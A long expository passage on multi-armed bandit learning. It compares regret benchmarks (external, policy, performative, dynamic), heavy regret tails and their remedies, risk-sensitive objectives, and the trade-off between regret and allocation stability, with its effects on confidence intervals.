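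Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the benchmark in such cases describes something that could never happen: the world reacts to the system's actual choices while the system somehow plays different ones. They propose policy regret, which lets the world react to the benchmark's own choices. If rₜ now depends on every action up to round t, then

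policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

Always showing sensational content has a policy regret of 500 − 300.3 = 199.7. Always showing plain content has a policy regret of zero but an external regret of 100, because sensational content would have given 0.1 more reward in any single round.

No system can keep both kinds of regret low on this site. In every round, sensational content yields 0.1 more reward than plain content, so external regret is 0.1 times the number of plain rounds. But sensational content also lowers the next round's reward by 0.3, for a net loss of 0.2, so policy regret is about 0.2 times the number of sensational rounds. External regret is therefore sublinear only if almost every round is sensational, and policy regret then grows linearly.

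Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that this conflict can occur with any fixed memory of two or more rounds. In their example, repeating the same action always gives a reward of 0.5, while deviating gives 1 at first but zero afterwards. They consider such cases less likely when the other side pursues its own interests, and show that the conflict disappears if both sides use no-regret algorithms that respond gradually to each other.

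A system can even lower its external regret by making the alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues observe that if some action reduces the reward of every option to zero in the next round, repeating it keeps external regret constant. Both the system and the fixed actions it is compared with then receive almost no reward.

### When is low policy regret possible?

Arora and colleagues prove that no system can guarantee sublinear policy regret if rewards can depend on all of its past actions. Suppose a system has some probability p of choosing a particular action first. If it does, the reward is 0 in every later round, and if it chooses any other action first, the reward is 1 in every later round. Over T rounds, the expected policy regret is about pT, since a different first action would have avoided the loss. External regret is zero, because from the second round on every action gives the same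 reward.

Sublinear policy regret is possible if past actions affect rewards for only m rounds, but the system has to repeat each action long enough to see its lasting effect. If the news site usually shows sensational content and tries plain content for a single round, it earns 0.2 instead of 0.3, so plain content looks worse. If it instead chooses content for ten rounds at a time, it can compare the average rewards. After a sensational batch, another sensational batch averages 0.30 and a plain one 0.47. After a plain batch, the averages are 0.33 and 0.50. Plain content has the higher average in both cases, so an ordinary bandit policy that receives these averages will learn to show it.

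Batching slows learning down. With batches of τ rounds, the policy makes only T/τ decisions, so a policy with regret of order √T now has regret of order τ√(T/τ) = √(τT). The first m rounds of each batch still show the effects of the previous batch, which adds regret of order mT/τ. With τ of order T^(1/3), both terms are of order T^(2/3). Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method existed. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) settled most of the question by studying a system that is penalized whenever it changes arms, so that its loss depends on the previous round's choice as well as the current one. In the worst case, the system's regret is at least of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) gives the exact rate as (T/log T)^(2/3).

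Another approach is to model the reaction directly, by treating the news site as a Markov decision process whose state is the kind of content it showed last. The best policy for that process already takes the 0.3 penalty into account. However, Arora and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the memory. With two actions and a memory of 20 rounds, there would be over a million states.

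Policy regret is easier to work with when the system's designers know how the world responds. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) considers a machine whose next state depends on its current state, the control input and an outside disturbance, according to a known equation. Its algorithms can therefore simulate any alternative policy from the same starting state with the same disturbances, and calculate the resulting states and costs. A news site can't do the same calculation because it has no equation for how its readers respond.

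### Data that respond to the model

Predictions can also change what they are meant to predict. A travel-time forecast, for example, changes which roads people take and therefore how long their journeys last. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) measure each model by its expected loss on the data that arise once it is deployed. Performative regret is the sum, over all deployments, of the difference between this loss and the loss of the best model on the data that model would itself produce. The idea is the same as in policy regret, except that the data depend only on the current model and not on earlier ones.

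A common way to deal with changing data is to retrain the model on the latest data until the model stops changing. The resulting model is performatively stable, meaning that no other model would do better on the data this one produces. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that a stable model is not, in general, the best one, so retraining procedures that settle on a stable model do not have sublinear performative regret.

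The news site example shows why, assuming the site keeps each kind of content long enough for readers to respond. While the site runs plain content, sensational content has a payoff of 0.6 and plain content 0.5, so retraining switches the site to sensational content. Once readers have responded to the switch, the payoffs are 0.3 and 0.2, so further retraining leaves the site there. Sensational content is therefore the only stable choice, although it earns 0.3 per round and the site would earn 0.5 by staying with plain content.

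A predictor has one advantage over an ordinary bandit system, which is that each deployment yields data on which it can evaluate every model, not just the one it deployed. Its only unknown is how the data would shift under a different model. If similar models produce similar data, the possible shift is limited, and the predictor can rule out a model that looks bad enough without deploying it. The algorithm that Jagadeesan and colleagues build on this idea has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that grows with the sensitivity of the data to the model and vanishes when the data do not depend on the model.

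### Effects on later users

The harm from an action appeared almost at once in the examples so far, but it may instead spread over many later users, which statisticians call interference. A hotel's price today can affect what later guests will pay, and a vaccination message can influence people who never received it. *Foresighted Online Policy Optimization with Interference* (Xiang, Wang and Cai, 2025) defines two kinds of regret for such cases. Both compare the system with the policy that is best in the long run. One counts only the losses that have appeared by round T, and the other also counts later losses caused by actions up to round T.

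The difference can be large. Suppose each use of sensational content lowers payoffs by 0.0003 in each of the next 1,000 rounds, instead of by 0.3 in the next round. The total harm is the same, and plain content is still the better long-run choice.

| Rounds of sensational content | Regret from losses that have appeared | Regret from all losses caused |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −12.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 49.9 | 200 |

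After 500 rounds, a site that always shows sensational content is ahead of one that always shows plain content, although it has already caused enough harm to leave it 100 behind. Which measure is appropriate depends on whether the results affect anyone after the horizon.

Xiang and colleagues propose a policy, FRONT, that adds an action's estimated effect on later users to its effect on the current one. They prove that its regret is sublinear under both definitions, provided that outcomes follow their additive model and the weight of each past action is known. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, they compared FRONT with a policy that ignored interference and one that estimated it correctly but still maximised each user's immediate outcome. Counting losses that had appeared, the average regret of both alternatives settled at a positive constant, so their total regret was linear. Accounting for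 past actions did not prevent this in the second policy, because it ignored how its next action would affect later users.

They also fitted their model to 1,961 hotel bookings from 2007 and used it to simulate 20,000 customers. FRONT earned the most profit, but the simulation assumed the same kind of interference that FRONT is designed to handle, so the result is weak evidence of how much a real hotel would gain. *Learning to target with network interference* (2026) describes several other recent bandit methods that also assume a known network of influence.

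### The case for weak benchmarks, and the case against

The main argument for external regret is that a system can keep it low under very few assumptions. With a fixed number of arms, a system can achieve external regret of order √T even if an adversary sets the rewards in advance and varies them arbitrarily. In the coin-tossing example, where every system has a dynamic regret of 5,000, external regret averages only about 40. A designer who knows nothing about how the world will change can guarantee that the system will do about as well as the best fixed arm, but not that it will keep up with the best arm in every round.

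A guarantee against a weak benchmark can also be used to obtain one against a stronger benchmark. Besbes and colleagues show that any policy with external regret of order √T, if restarted at suitable intervals, has near-optimal dynamic regret under a variation budget. Restarting works because the environment hardly changes over a short enough interval, so the best fixed arm is nearly as good as the best sequence of arms.

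A demanding benchmark can lead to worse decisions. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, cite earlier work showing that dynamic regret can push designers towards too much exploration, with the system trying to find every brief improvement. They instead count regret only when the chosen arm's mean falls below a "good enough" threshold. If the means never change and at least one arm is above the threshold, total regret can stay below a constant however long the system runs.

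However, this advantage is fragile. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the arms' means change even once, at an unknown time, the best possible guarantee grows as log T. The system has to distinguish a real drop in an arm's mean from a run of bad luck, and longer unlucky runs become likely as the horizon grows. It must then either wait longer before reacting or mistakenly abandon good arms more often. A constant bound is again possible if one arm always stays above the threshold and no arm that meets the threshold later falls below it.

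People may mistake low regret against a weak benchmark for good performance. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) gives an example. In optimisation, researchers sometimes use "local" regret because finding the best solution is too hard. Local regret uses an average of recent losses to measure how far the system is from a point where no small adjustment would help. The paper shows that local regret can be sublinear while dynamic regret is linear, even in convex problems, where any such point is the best solution. This can happen because a moving average of past losses can have a different minimum from the current loss.

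If rewards change over time but do not depend on the system's past choices, low external regret guarantees a reward close to that of the best fixed arm, though that may not be good enough. The guarantee fails if past choices affect later rewards. For example, the news site can achieve zero external regret by always showing sensational content, but would earn two thirds more by always showing plain content. The benchmark in such cases has to include the effects of the system's choices, even if the resulting guarantee is weaker or needs stronger assumptions.

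## Can a system with low expected regret still do very badly in a single run?

Expected regret is an average over all the runs a system might have, and very different sets of runs can have the same average. Suppose that a steady system has a regret of 100 in every run, while an erratic system has a regret of 10 in 99.1 per cent of runs and 10,000 in the other 0.9 per cent. The erratic system's expected regret is

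0.991 × 10 + 0.009 × 10,000 = 99.9,

so the two systems look equally good by this measure. A test may even favour the erratic one. In a simulation of 100 runs, there is a 40 per cent chance that no bad run occurs, and its average regret then comes out at 10.

Very bad runs usually result from the system's choices, not from noise in the rewards. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design for Online Learning* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) splits realised regret into pseudo-regret and noise, and shows that the probability of noise adding more than x to the regret over T rounds is at most exp(−x²/(2σ²T)), where σ measures the noise in a single reward. For a shop with 10,000 visitors, σ is at most 0.5, so the chance of losing more than 200 sales to noise is at most about 0.03 per cent. Noise largely cancels out over many rounds, but a system stuck on the wrong arm loses the gap between that arm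 and the best one in every round.

### A tail that falls as 1/x

The regret tail is the probability that regret in a single run exceeds a large value, x. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied this tail for policies that attain the Lai–Robbins bound, such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. For many families of reward distributions, they prove that

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x.

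The result covers values of x from any fixed power of T below 1, such as T^0.1, up to a constant fraction of T.

Here ≈ means only that the logarithm of the probability, divided by the logarithm of 1/x, tends to 1 as T grows. Tails of 1/x, 50/x and (ln x)³/x all satisfy this, so the theorem describes how fast the probability falls but not how large it is at a particular horizon. The fall is still slow, since doubling x roughly halves the probability, whereas for a normal distribution, going from two to four standard deviations above the mean divides it by about 700.

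Policies that attain the Lai–Robbins bound have nearly the heaviest regret tail that logarithmic expected regret allows. If regret exceeds x with probability p, those runs alone contribute at least px to expected regret, so p is at most the expected regret divided by x. When expected regret is logarithmic, this limit is of order ln T / x, and these policies come close to it.

Most runs show no sign of the problem. For normal rewards with standard deviation 1, a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, formulas from Fan and Glynn's earlier work give a typical regret of about 230, give or take 96. But those formulas leave out the rare runs with very large regret. When the 1/x tail applies, the expected square of regret grows roughly as T, so the standard deviation over all runs grows roughly as √T, while the mean grows only as ln T.

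### How a system loses the best arm

Large regret usually begins with a few bad results from the best arm. Suppose that, in the shop whose messages sell to 60 and 50 per cent of visitors, the first n visitors who see the stronger message all decline. At visitor t, KL-UCB's index for that message is the highest sales rate r that satisfies n × KL(0, r) ≤ ln t. Since KL(0, r) is −ln(1 − r), the index is 1 − t^(−1/n), which does not reach 0.5, the weaker message's sales rate, until about visitor 2ⁿ. After 10 refusals, the policy does not try the stronger message again until about visitor 1,000, and after 17 refusals, until about visitor 131,000.

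Each time the number of visitors doubles, the stronger message thus gets roughly one more trial, which fails with probability 0.4. The chance that the message is still lost at visitor x is therefore roughly 0.4^(log₂ x) = x^(−1.32). This chance falls slightly faster than 1/x, but still only as a power of x. With sales rates of 51 and 50 per cent, the exponent would be −1.03.

As with a greedy policy, overrating an inferior arm is less harmful than underrating the best one. To stay overrated, an inferior arm would need unusually high rewards in a number of rounds proportional to T, and the probability of this falls exponentially with T. The best arm can stay underrated after only about ln T unusually low rewards. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the inferior arms' averages are almost always close to their true means.

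The same reasoning gives the exponent for other reward distributions. Let μ⋆ be the mean of the best arm and μ₂ that of the second-best, and suppose that the best arm's early rewards look as if their mean were z, which is below μ₂. The policy then plays the arm about ln T / KL(z, μ₂) times. Each of those rewards multiplies the probability of the run by about e^(−KL(z, μ⋆)), so the probability of the whole sequence is about T^(−c), where

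c = KL(z, μ⋆) / KL(z, μ₂).

The most likely disaster is the one with the smallest c. For normal rewards with a gap of 0.1, c is 4 if z is 0.1 below μ₂, 1.21 if z is 1 below, and 1.02 if z is 10 below. Normal rewards have no lower bound, so c can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Fan and Glynn call a family of distributions "discrimination equivalent" if c can always approach 1 in this way. The 1/x result requires this condition, which holds for normal rewards with a known variance and for a family built from the uniform distribution. It fails if the lowest possible reward has a positive probability, for example when a visitor might not buy anything. The tail is then lighter than 1/x but still a power of x, and every family includes problems with small gaps where the exponent is close to −1.

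Adding more inferior arms raises expected regret but does not change KL-UCB's tail exponent, which depends only on the two best arms. A system has to underestimate both better arms to spend most of its time on the third-best. These results are about very long horizons, but Fan and Glynn's simulations of KL-UCB came close to the predicted exponents within 3,400 to 10,000 rounds.

### When the rewards do not fit the model

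A policy must assume something about the noise to decide when bad results justify neglecting an arm. If the real noise is greater than assumed, the policy neglects the best arm too easily. The same problem arose in an earlier example, where UCB1 became almost greedy because a shop counted each sale as ten pounds without adjusting the formula.

Fan and Glynn calculate the effect of assuming the wrong variance in a version of KL-UCB designed for normal rewards. If the true variance is v times the assumed variance, the probability that regret exceeds x falls as x^(−1/v). When v is greater than 1, runs with regret proportional to T are common enough that expected regret grows at least roughly as T^(1 − 1/v). The same result holds for Thompson sampling with normal priors.

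Rewards that depend on earlier rewards have a similar effect, even if the policy assumes the right variance. If a share β of each reward's deviation from the mean carries over to the arm's next reward, bad results come in runs, and a few trials provide less evidence than the policy assumes. Fan and Glynn prove that the tail then falls no faster than x^(−(1 − β)/(1 + β)), and their simulations suggest that it falls at about this rate.

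| Departure from the model | Tail exponent | Expected regret grows at least roughly as |
|---|---|---|
| True variance 1.5 times the assumed variance | −0.67 | T^0.33 |
| True variance 4 times the assumed variance | −0.25 | T^0.75 |
| Carry-over β of 0.5 | −0.33 | T^0.67 |
| Carry-over β of 0.9 | −0.05 | T^0.95 |

Sale-or-no-sale rewards have the same weakness. Suppose the best message sells to 80 per cent of visitors and the next best to 70 per cent. If visitors decide independently, the tail exponent is −1.34. If instead the best message sells with probability 0.875 after a sale and 0.5 after a refusal, it still sells to 80 per cent overall, but the exponent becomes −0.58, and expected regret grows at least roughly as T^0.42.

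Fan and Glynn conclude that even the slightest error in the model can rule out logarithmic regret. That is true in the limit, but a slight error may not matter in practice. If the true variance is 5 per cent higher than the model assumes, expected regret grows roughly as T^0.048. Ignoring constants, this does not overtake ln T until T has more than 40 digits. The larger errors in the table matter much sooner.

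### Lighter tails and their price

A system can reduce the risk by continuing to try arms that have done badly. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB so that it needs (1 + b) times as much evidence before it rules out a possible mean for an arm. The tail of the regret distribution then falls as x^−(1+b) or faster, and expected regret is (1 + b) times the Lai–Robbins value in the long run. With b = 1, the shop would try a lost message about twice, instead of once, each time the number of visitors doubles. The tail exponent would change from −1.32 to −2.64, and expected regret would double.

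Fan and Glynn prove that protection against very large regret requires higher expected regret. If a policy's probability of regret proportional to T falls as T^−(1+b) on every problem in the class, its expected regret must be at least (1 + b) times the Lai–Robbins value.

The extra exploration also protects against errors in the model. For normal rewards, expected regret remains logarithmic if the true variance is at most (1 + b) times the assumed variance. For rewards with carry-over, Fan and Glynn report only simulation results. With β = 0.45, about 2.9 times the usual exploration brought the tail exponent to roughly −1.1 over 10,000 rounds.

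Exploring more by a constant factor still leaves a tail that falls as a power of x. Simchi-Levi and colleagues wanted a light tail, meaning that even on the worst problem, the probability of regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as exp(−T^β), up to constants, for some β above zero. They prove that no consistent policy can achieve this. Ordinary high-probability bounds do not solve the problem either, because the user has to choose δ, the probability that the bound fails, in advance, and making it exponentially small raises expected regret above order √T.

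Simchi-Levi and colleagues instead give up consistency and keep the worst-case guarantee. A standard policy adds a bonus of σ√(η ln T / n) to the average of an arm with n trials, where η is a tuning parameter. Theirs adds

σ√(η T ln T) / n,

which is larger by a factor of √(T/n). With 100,000 rounds, the new bonus is 100 times the standard one after 10 trials but only 10 times as large after 1,000. The system therefore keeps trying an arm that starts badly, but reduces its exploration more quickly as evidence builds up.

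With this bonus, worst-case expected regret is at most of order √(T ln T) for a fixed number of arms, which is close to the best possible. The probability of regret proportional to T falls as exp(−c√T) for some constant c, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that no policy with near-optimal worst-case regret can make it fall faster.

The drawback is higher regret on easy problems. The bonus of an inferior arm exceeds the gap Δ until the system has played the arm about σ√(η T ln T) / Δ times, so the arm adds about σ√(η T ln T) to regret regardless of the gap. With σ = η = 1 and 100,000 rounds, this is roughly 1,000. The Lai–Robbins formula gives 230 for a gap of 0.1 and 23 for a gap of 1.

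Simchi-Levi and colleagues also ran each policy 5,000 times on arms with means of 0.2 and 0.8, normal noise and a horizon of 500. Under the standard policies, a noticeable share of runs earned about 100 in total, roughly what a system would earn by always playing the worse arm. With the new bonus, such runs almost disappeared. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard policies, because the experiment gave them little exploration, and the bad runs were most common where exploration was lowest.

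A designer can also accept somewhat higher expected regret to make very bad runs rarer. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) lets expected regret over T rounds grow as T^β on any fixed problem, for some β up to one half. The probability of regret above x can then be as low as about exp(−T^β) if the system knows the horizon T, and about exp(−x^β) if it does not, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, β = 0.25 and x = 10,000, the exponent is about −32 with a known horizon and −10 without one. Knowing the horizon therefore makes bad runs much rarer, even though it is not needed for low expected regret.

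Fan and Glynn's matching upper and lower bounds for KL-UCB apply to families of distributions described by a single number. In April 2026, Panda and Agrawal extended the analysis to much broader classes in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. They generalise KL-UCB to a policy that attains the best possible logarithmic rate for these classes, and prove that the probability of its regret exceeding x falls at least about as fast as 1/x. Logarithmic expected regret already implies this for large x, but their result also covers smaller values.

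Their bound is exact for discrimination-equivalent classes. They also find the exact exponent when rewards can take only a finite set of known values, such as one to five stars. The true exponent remains unknown for rewards that can take any value between two limits and for classes that only limit the size of a moment. Panda and Agrawal give clinical trials as a case where the tail matters, since a bad run could expose many patients to an inferior treatment.

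Using the "good enough" benchmark described earlier can remove the conflict between low expected regret and a light tail. If some arm meets the threshold, the SELECT-LITE policy from *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) has constant expected regret and a light tail that does not get worse as the horizon grows.

### Risk in a reward and risk in a run

Another approach is to include risk in the measure of success. A mean-variance objective penalises the average result by some multiple of the variance. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 per cent. For the erratic system, the worst 1 per cent of runs consists of the 0.9 per cent with a regret of 10,000 and another 0.1 per cent with a regret of 10, so the average is

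(0.009 × 10,000 + 0.001 × 10) / 0.01 = 9,001.

| System | Expected regret | Standard deviation | Average regret in the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Erratic | 99.9 | 943 | 9,001 |

How much this matters depends partly on the number of runs. A company that runs the erratic system on 10,000 separate problems can expect about 90 bad runs, and its average regret will probably be within 10 of the expected 99.9. Expected regret may be a reasonable measure for this company if no single bad run can ruin it. A hospital that runs only one trial has no other runs to make up for a bad one.

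These measures can also capture a different kind of risk when applied to the individual rewards within a run. Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, in *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives*, give the example of a drug that has the best average result but kills some patients. Suppose drug A has a value of 10 for 95 per cent of patients and −50 for the rest, while drug B has a value of 6 for everyone. Drug A has the higher mean (7 against 6), so ordinary regret increases by 1 each time a patient receives drug B. But the worst 10 per cent of drug A's results are half −50 and half 10, which average −20. Drug B's average is still 6, so CVaR at the 10 per cent level favours drug B.

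If a hospital always prescribes drug A to 10,000 independent patients, the total value is about 70,000 with a standard deviation of only 1,300. The total therefore carries little risk, although about 500 patients are badly harmed. The shop can lose at most one sale per visitor, but its total is at risk because if it drops its best message, it misses sales for most of the run.

Variable individual rewards and rare runs with very high regret are different risks and need different remedies. A risk-sensitive objective addresses the first and can change which arm is best. A policy with a light regret tail addresses the second. The best arm is still the one with the highest mean, but the system is less likely to stop playing it by mistake.

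Risk-sensitive objectives also make the benchmark harder to define. The value of the next reward can depend on earlier rewards, so Cassel and colleagues point out that the best policy may switch arms even when every distribution is known. Switching can also add variance. If one arm always gives a reward of 0 and another always gives 1, dividing time equally between them produces rewards with a variance of 0.25, although neither arm varies. *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling* (2025) accounts for this with a separate switching penalty. The Sharpe ratio is the mean divided by the standard deviation.

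Cassel and colleagues give conditions under which always playing one arm is nearly optimal in the long run. They then use optimistic policies similar to UCB1 to achieve regret per round of order log T / T for sufficiently smooth objectives. Their regret is still an average over runs, so a system can have low expected regret for CVaR within a run and still, in rare runs, choose the more dangerous drug for most patients.

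## Does low regret give repeatable allocations and reliable conclusions?

If two arms are equally good, a system can divide its rounds between them in any proportion without adding to its regret. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Bandit Allocational Instability*, simulated Thompson sampling on two arms that each gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. In 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds each, the number of times the system chose the first arm spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000, although the pseudo-regret was zero in every run. If the system had tossed a fair coin in each round, that number would have had a standard deviation of about 35, and nearly every run would have ended between 2,400 and 2,600.

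Thompson sampling turns small chance differences between arms into large differences in allocation. Suppose a shop shows each of two equally good messages to 1,000 visitors and then switches to Thompson sampling. By then, one message will typically be ahead by about 2 percentage points through luck. The posterior uncertainty about the difference is about as large as this lead, so the system shows the leading message to roughly 84 per cent of the next visitors. More data do not bring the shares back to one half. With a million visitors per message, the typical lead would be much smaller, but the posteriors would be narrower by the same factor, so the leader's share would again be about 84 per cent.

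The shop has no reason to prefer that its visitors see one of two equally good messages over the other. The allocation matters more when each arm is a person or a business. Chen and Lu describe a platform that recommends the work of independent creators, and a creator's pull count is the traffic they receive. Two equally good creators could, by luck, get audiences of very different sizes. Chen and Lu expect this to seem unfair, drive some creators away and make others put in less effort. Sellers in an online marketplace face the same risk. In a clinical trial, a treatment's pull count is the number of patients who receive it, and this also determines how much doctors learn about the treatment.

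### The trade-off between regret and allocation variability

Chen and Lu measure the problem by allocation variability, S, which is the largest standard deviation, over arms, of the pull count at the horizon. A system can reduce S to zero by playing the arms in rotation, but then its regret is linear whenever one arm is worse. For systems that treat identical arms alike and have sublinear worst-case regret, R, they prove that

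R × S ≥ C T^(3/2)

for some constant C above zero, once T is large enough. Both R and S are the worst values over a whole class of bandits, and they can occur on different bandits. Ignoring constants, a system with a worst-case regret of 10,000 over a million rounds has a worst-case variability of at least 100,000 plays. Reducing that variability to 10,000 plays would raise the regret to 100,000.

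The proof depends on how quickly a system must respond to a small gap. Take two arms with normal rewards of standard deviation 1, and let g(Δ) be the expected number of times the system pulls the inferior arm in T pulls when the gap is Δ. With no gap, g is T/2. Regret equals Δ g(Δ), so to keep regret from ever exceeding R, g must fall to T/4 by the time the gap reaches 4R/T. However, with at most T pulls, a system cannot reliably distinguish two gaps that differ by less than about 1/√T. Only about 4R/√T steps of that size fit between a gap of zero and a gap of 4R/T, so g must fall by about T^(3/2)/(16R) or more in at least one of them. Within that step, the system behaves in some runs as if the gap were at one end and in other runs as if it were at the other, so its pull count varies by about the same amount.

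Over a million rounds with a regret of at most 1,000, g has to fall from 500,000 to 250,000 by the time the gap reaches 0.004. This takes about four steps, with an average fall of 62,500 plays per step. If regret could reach 10,000, there would be about 40 steps, with an average fall of 6,250 plays per step.

A policy is minimax-optimal if its worst-case regret has the lowest possible order, which is √T for a fixed number of arms. The bound implies that the worst-case variability of such a policy is of order T, the largest order possible for a pull count. Chen and Lu show that with two normal arms, variability reaches this order whenever the gap is at most a constant times 1/√T. UCB1, whose worst-case regret is higher by a factor of √(log T), has variability of at least order T/√(log T). Even a policy with barely sublinear regret has variability that grows faster than √T.

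Chen and Lu's UCB-f policy lets a designer choose a point along this trade-off. It plays the arm with the highest value of

(average reward) + f(t) / √nᵢ,

where f is a function that the designer chooses in advance. With f(t) = √(2 ln t), this is UCB1. A larger f gives the pull counts more influence on the next choice and the noisy averages less, so the system returns sooner to an arm that has had an unlucky start. If f grows at least as fast as ln t and no faster than √t, worst-case regret is at most of order √T f(T), and variability is at most of order T ln T / f(T). Their product is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. With f(t) = t^(1/4) ln t, both are of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

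The best point depends on how much the people the arms represent dislike fluctuations. Chen and Lu suppose a platform wants to minimise regret plus S^ρ, where a higher ρ means a stronger dislike. If ρ is below one half, the platform should keep regret as low as possible. If ρ is 1, the T^(3/4) compromise is close to the best worst-case result. If ρ is above 2, even the smallest variability that learning requires does too much harm, and the platform should show all creators in rotation.

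These results left open how the trade-off depends on the number of arms. They also did not apply at any particular horizon, because a system could rotate its arms up to that horizon and start learning only afterwards. In August 2026, Wang, Ye and Zhong proved in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* that R × S is at least a constant times T^(3/2) for every number of arms K and every horizon above K, provided that regret stays below a fixed fraction of T. The constant does not depend on K. So if regret is minimax-optimal, which means of order √(KT), variability is at least of order T/√K.

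Suppose a platform picked one of K equal creators at random and sent all T visitors to that creator. Each creator's traffic would have a standard deviation of about T/√K. For 100 creators and a million visitors, this is about 100,000, ten times the average audience. In the worst case, traffic under an algorithm with minimax-optimal regret is as unpredictable as in this lottery, up to a constant factor.

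Wang, Ye and Zhong also give a policy, SLE-UCB, for which R × S is within a factor of log K of the lower bound. SLE-UCB changes UCB1's index in two ways. First, it uses the lowest value that the arm's index has had at any pull count so far, so a lucky reward cannot raise the index. Second, it adds a term proportional to ln(T/nᵢ), which falls at a known rate each time the system plays the arm. With both changes, an arm's index always falls as its pull count rises, and replacing a single reward can change the final pull counts only slightly. Raising the tuning parameter that scales the added term increases regret and lowers variability.

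Reducing allocation variability requires a much larger increase in regret than reducing the risk of very high regret in a single run. With Fan and Glynn's version of KL-UCB, doubling expected regret can change the regret tail from 1/x to 1/x². For a policy already on the R × S curve, cutting variability to a tenth requires about ten times the worst-case regret. Heavy regret tails arise when one arm is clearly inferior, so a moderate number of extra trials can reveal a mistake. Allocation varies most when the arms are nearly equal, and extra trials then provide little evidence about which is better.

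For the same reason, large swings in allocation may barely affect regret. Chen and Lu show that for two arms under UCB-f, the worst-case standard deviation of pseudo-regret stays close to √T, up to logarithmic factors, for any choice of f. A designer who checks only the variation in regret between runs would not notice that the audiences of two similar creators vary by hundreds of thousands.

### Why confidence intervals need stable pull counts

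Analysts often estimate an arm's value by its average reward, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.96σ/√N on either side, where N is the arm's pull count and σ is the standard deviation of a reward. This interval relies on the error in the average, divided by σ/√N, having a standard normal distribution, which is approximately true when N is large and fixed in advance. In a bandit, N depends on the rewards, so the sample size is linked to the error in the average.

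Sampling stability is a condition under which the usual interval still works. A policy has this property if, for every arm i, there is a fixed sequence nᵢ* that grows without limit and for which Nᵢ/nᵢ* converges to 1 in probability. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, explain why it is sufficient by writing the standardised error as

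√(nᵢ*/Nᵢ) × (sum of the noise in arm i's rewards) / (σ√nᵢ*).

Stability makes the first factor converge to 1. It also makes the total variance of the noise settle at a fixed value, so the second factor is approximately normal by a version of the central limit theorem. If the policy is not stable, the analyst combines runs with very different amounts of data, and the runs with little data tend to be those in which the arm's rewards were low by chance. Praharaj and Khamaru describe stability as sufficient and nearly necessary for approximate normality.

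UCB1 is stable. Thompson sampling is stable when there is a single best arm, but not when two arms tie for best. Praharaj and Khamaru prove that nine minimax-optimal policies, including MOSS, are unstable when all arms are identical, because the exploration bonus that keeps their worst-case regret low is small. With two arms and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, MOSS adds a bonus of 0.83/√n to the average of an arm played n = 2,500 times, while UCB1 adds about 4.3/√n. If σ is 1, the error in that average is typically 1/√n, so it can easily exceed MOSS's bonus but rarely exceeds UCB1's. Under MOSS, an arm that is slightly ahead after a quarter of the rounds may therefore receive all the remaining plays. The probability that one of two identical arms receives at least three quarters of the plays does not tend to zero as the horizon grows.

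They also simulated each of these policies for 10,000 rounds on two identical arms with standard normal rewards. For every policy, the usual confidence interval contained the true mean substantially less often than it should have. Some intervals remain valid however the data are collected, but Praharaj and Khamaru note that these are often much wider.

Praharaj and Khamaru left open whether any policy could be both stable and minimax-optimal. Chen and Lu's results imply that none can, because with two identical normal arms, a minimax-optimal policy's pull counts must vary by an amount of order T. They conclude that normality probably fails for these policies, or at least cannot be proved with current methods.

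UCB1 gives up only a factor of √(log T) in worst-case regret, and this is enough to make it stable in the limit. But getting close to that limit can take a very large number of rounds. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) approximates UCB1's pull counts by assuming that the algorithm keeps the indices of all arms equal. For the two arms in Chen and Lu's simulation, this approximation gives an average of 2,500 plays with a standard deviation of about 430, or 17 per cent of the average. At five billion rounds, the standard deviation would still be about 11 per cent of the average.

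### Averages that come out too low

Even when the pull counts are stable, the averages are biased downwards. Suppose a system tries an arm that gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the first reward is 0, it never tries the arm again. If the first reward is 1, it tries the arm once more and then stops. The arm's average is 0 in half of the runs, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter, so its expected value is 0.375, although the true mean is 0.5. The bias arises because the system collects a second reward only when the first is 1, and that second reward can lower the average but can't raise it.

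*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that this downward bias affects each arm and illustrates it with several common policies. In simulations with five arms, several averages were often too low at once. An analyst can therefore underestimate every option, including the one the system chose most.

Wang, Chen and Lu calculate the size of the bias for UCB1 and related policies. For two equally good arms with σ = 1, their formula gives each arm's average a downward bias of about 0.12 standard errors after 10,000 rounds and 0.07 after ten billion. If the bias were the only distortion, an analyst using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly conclude in about 6.3 per cent of runs that an arm falls short of a target it exactly meets. In a two-sided test, the main errors cancel out. The distortion from UCB1 is fairly modest, and much smaller than the failures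 Praharaj and Khamaru found under minimax-optimal policies.

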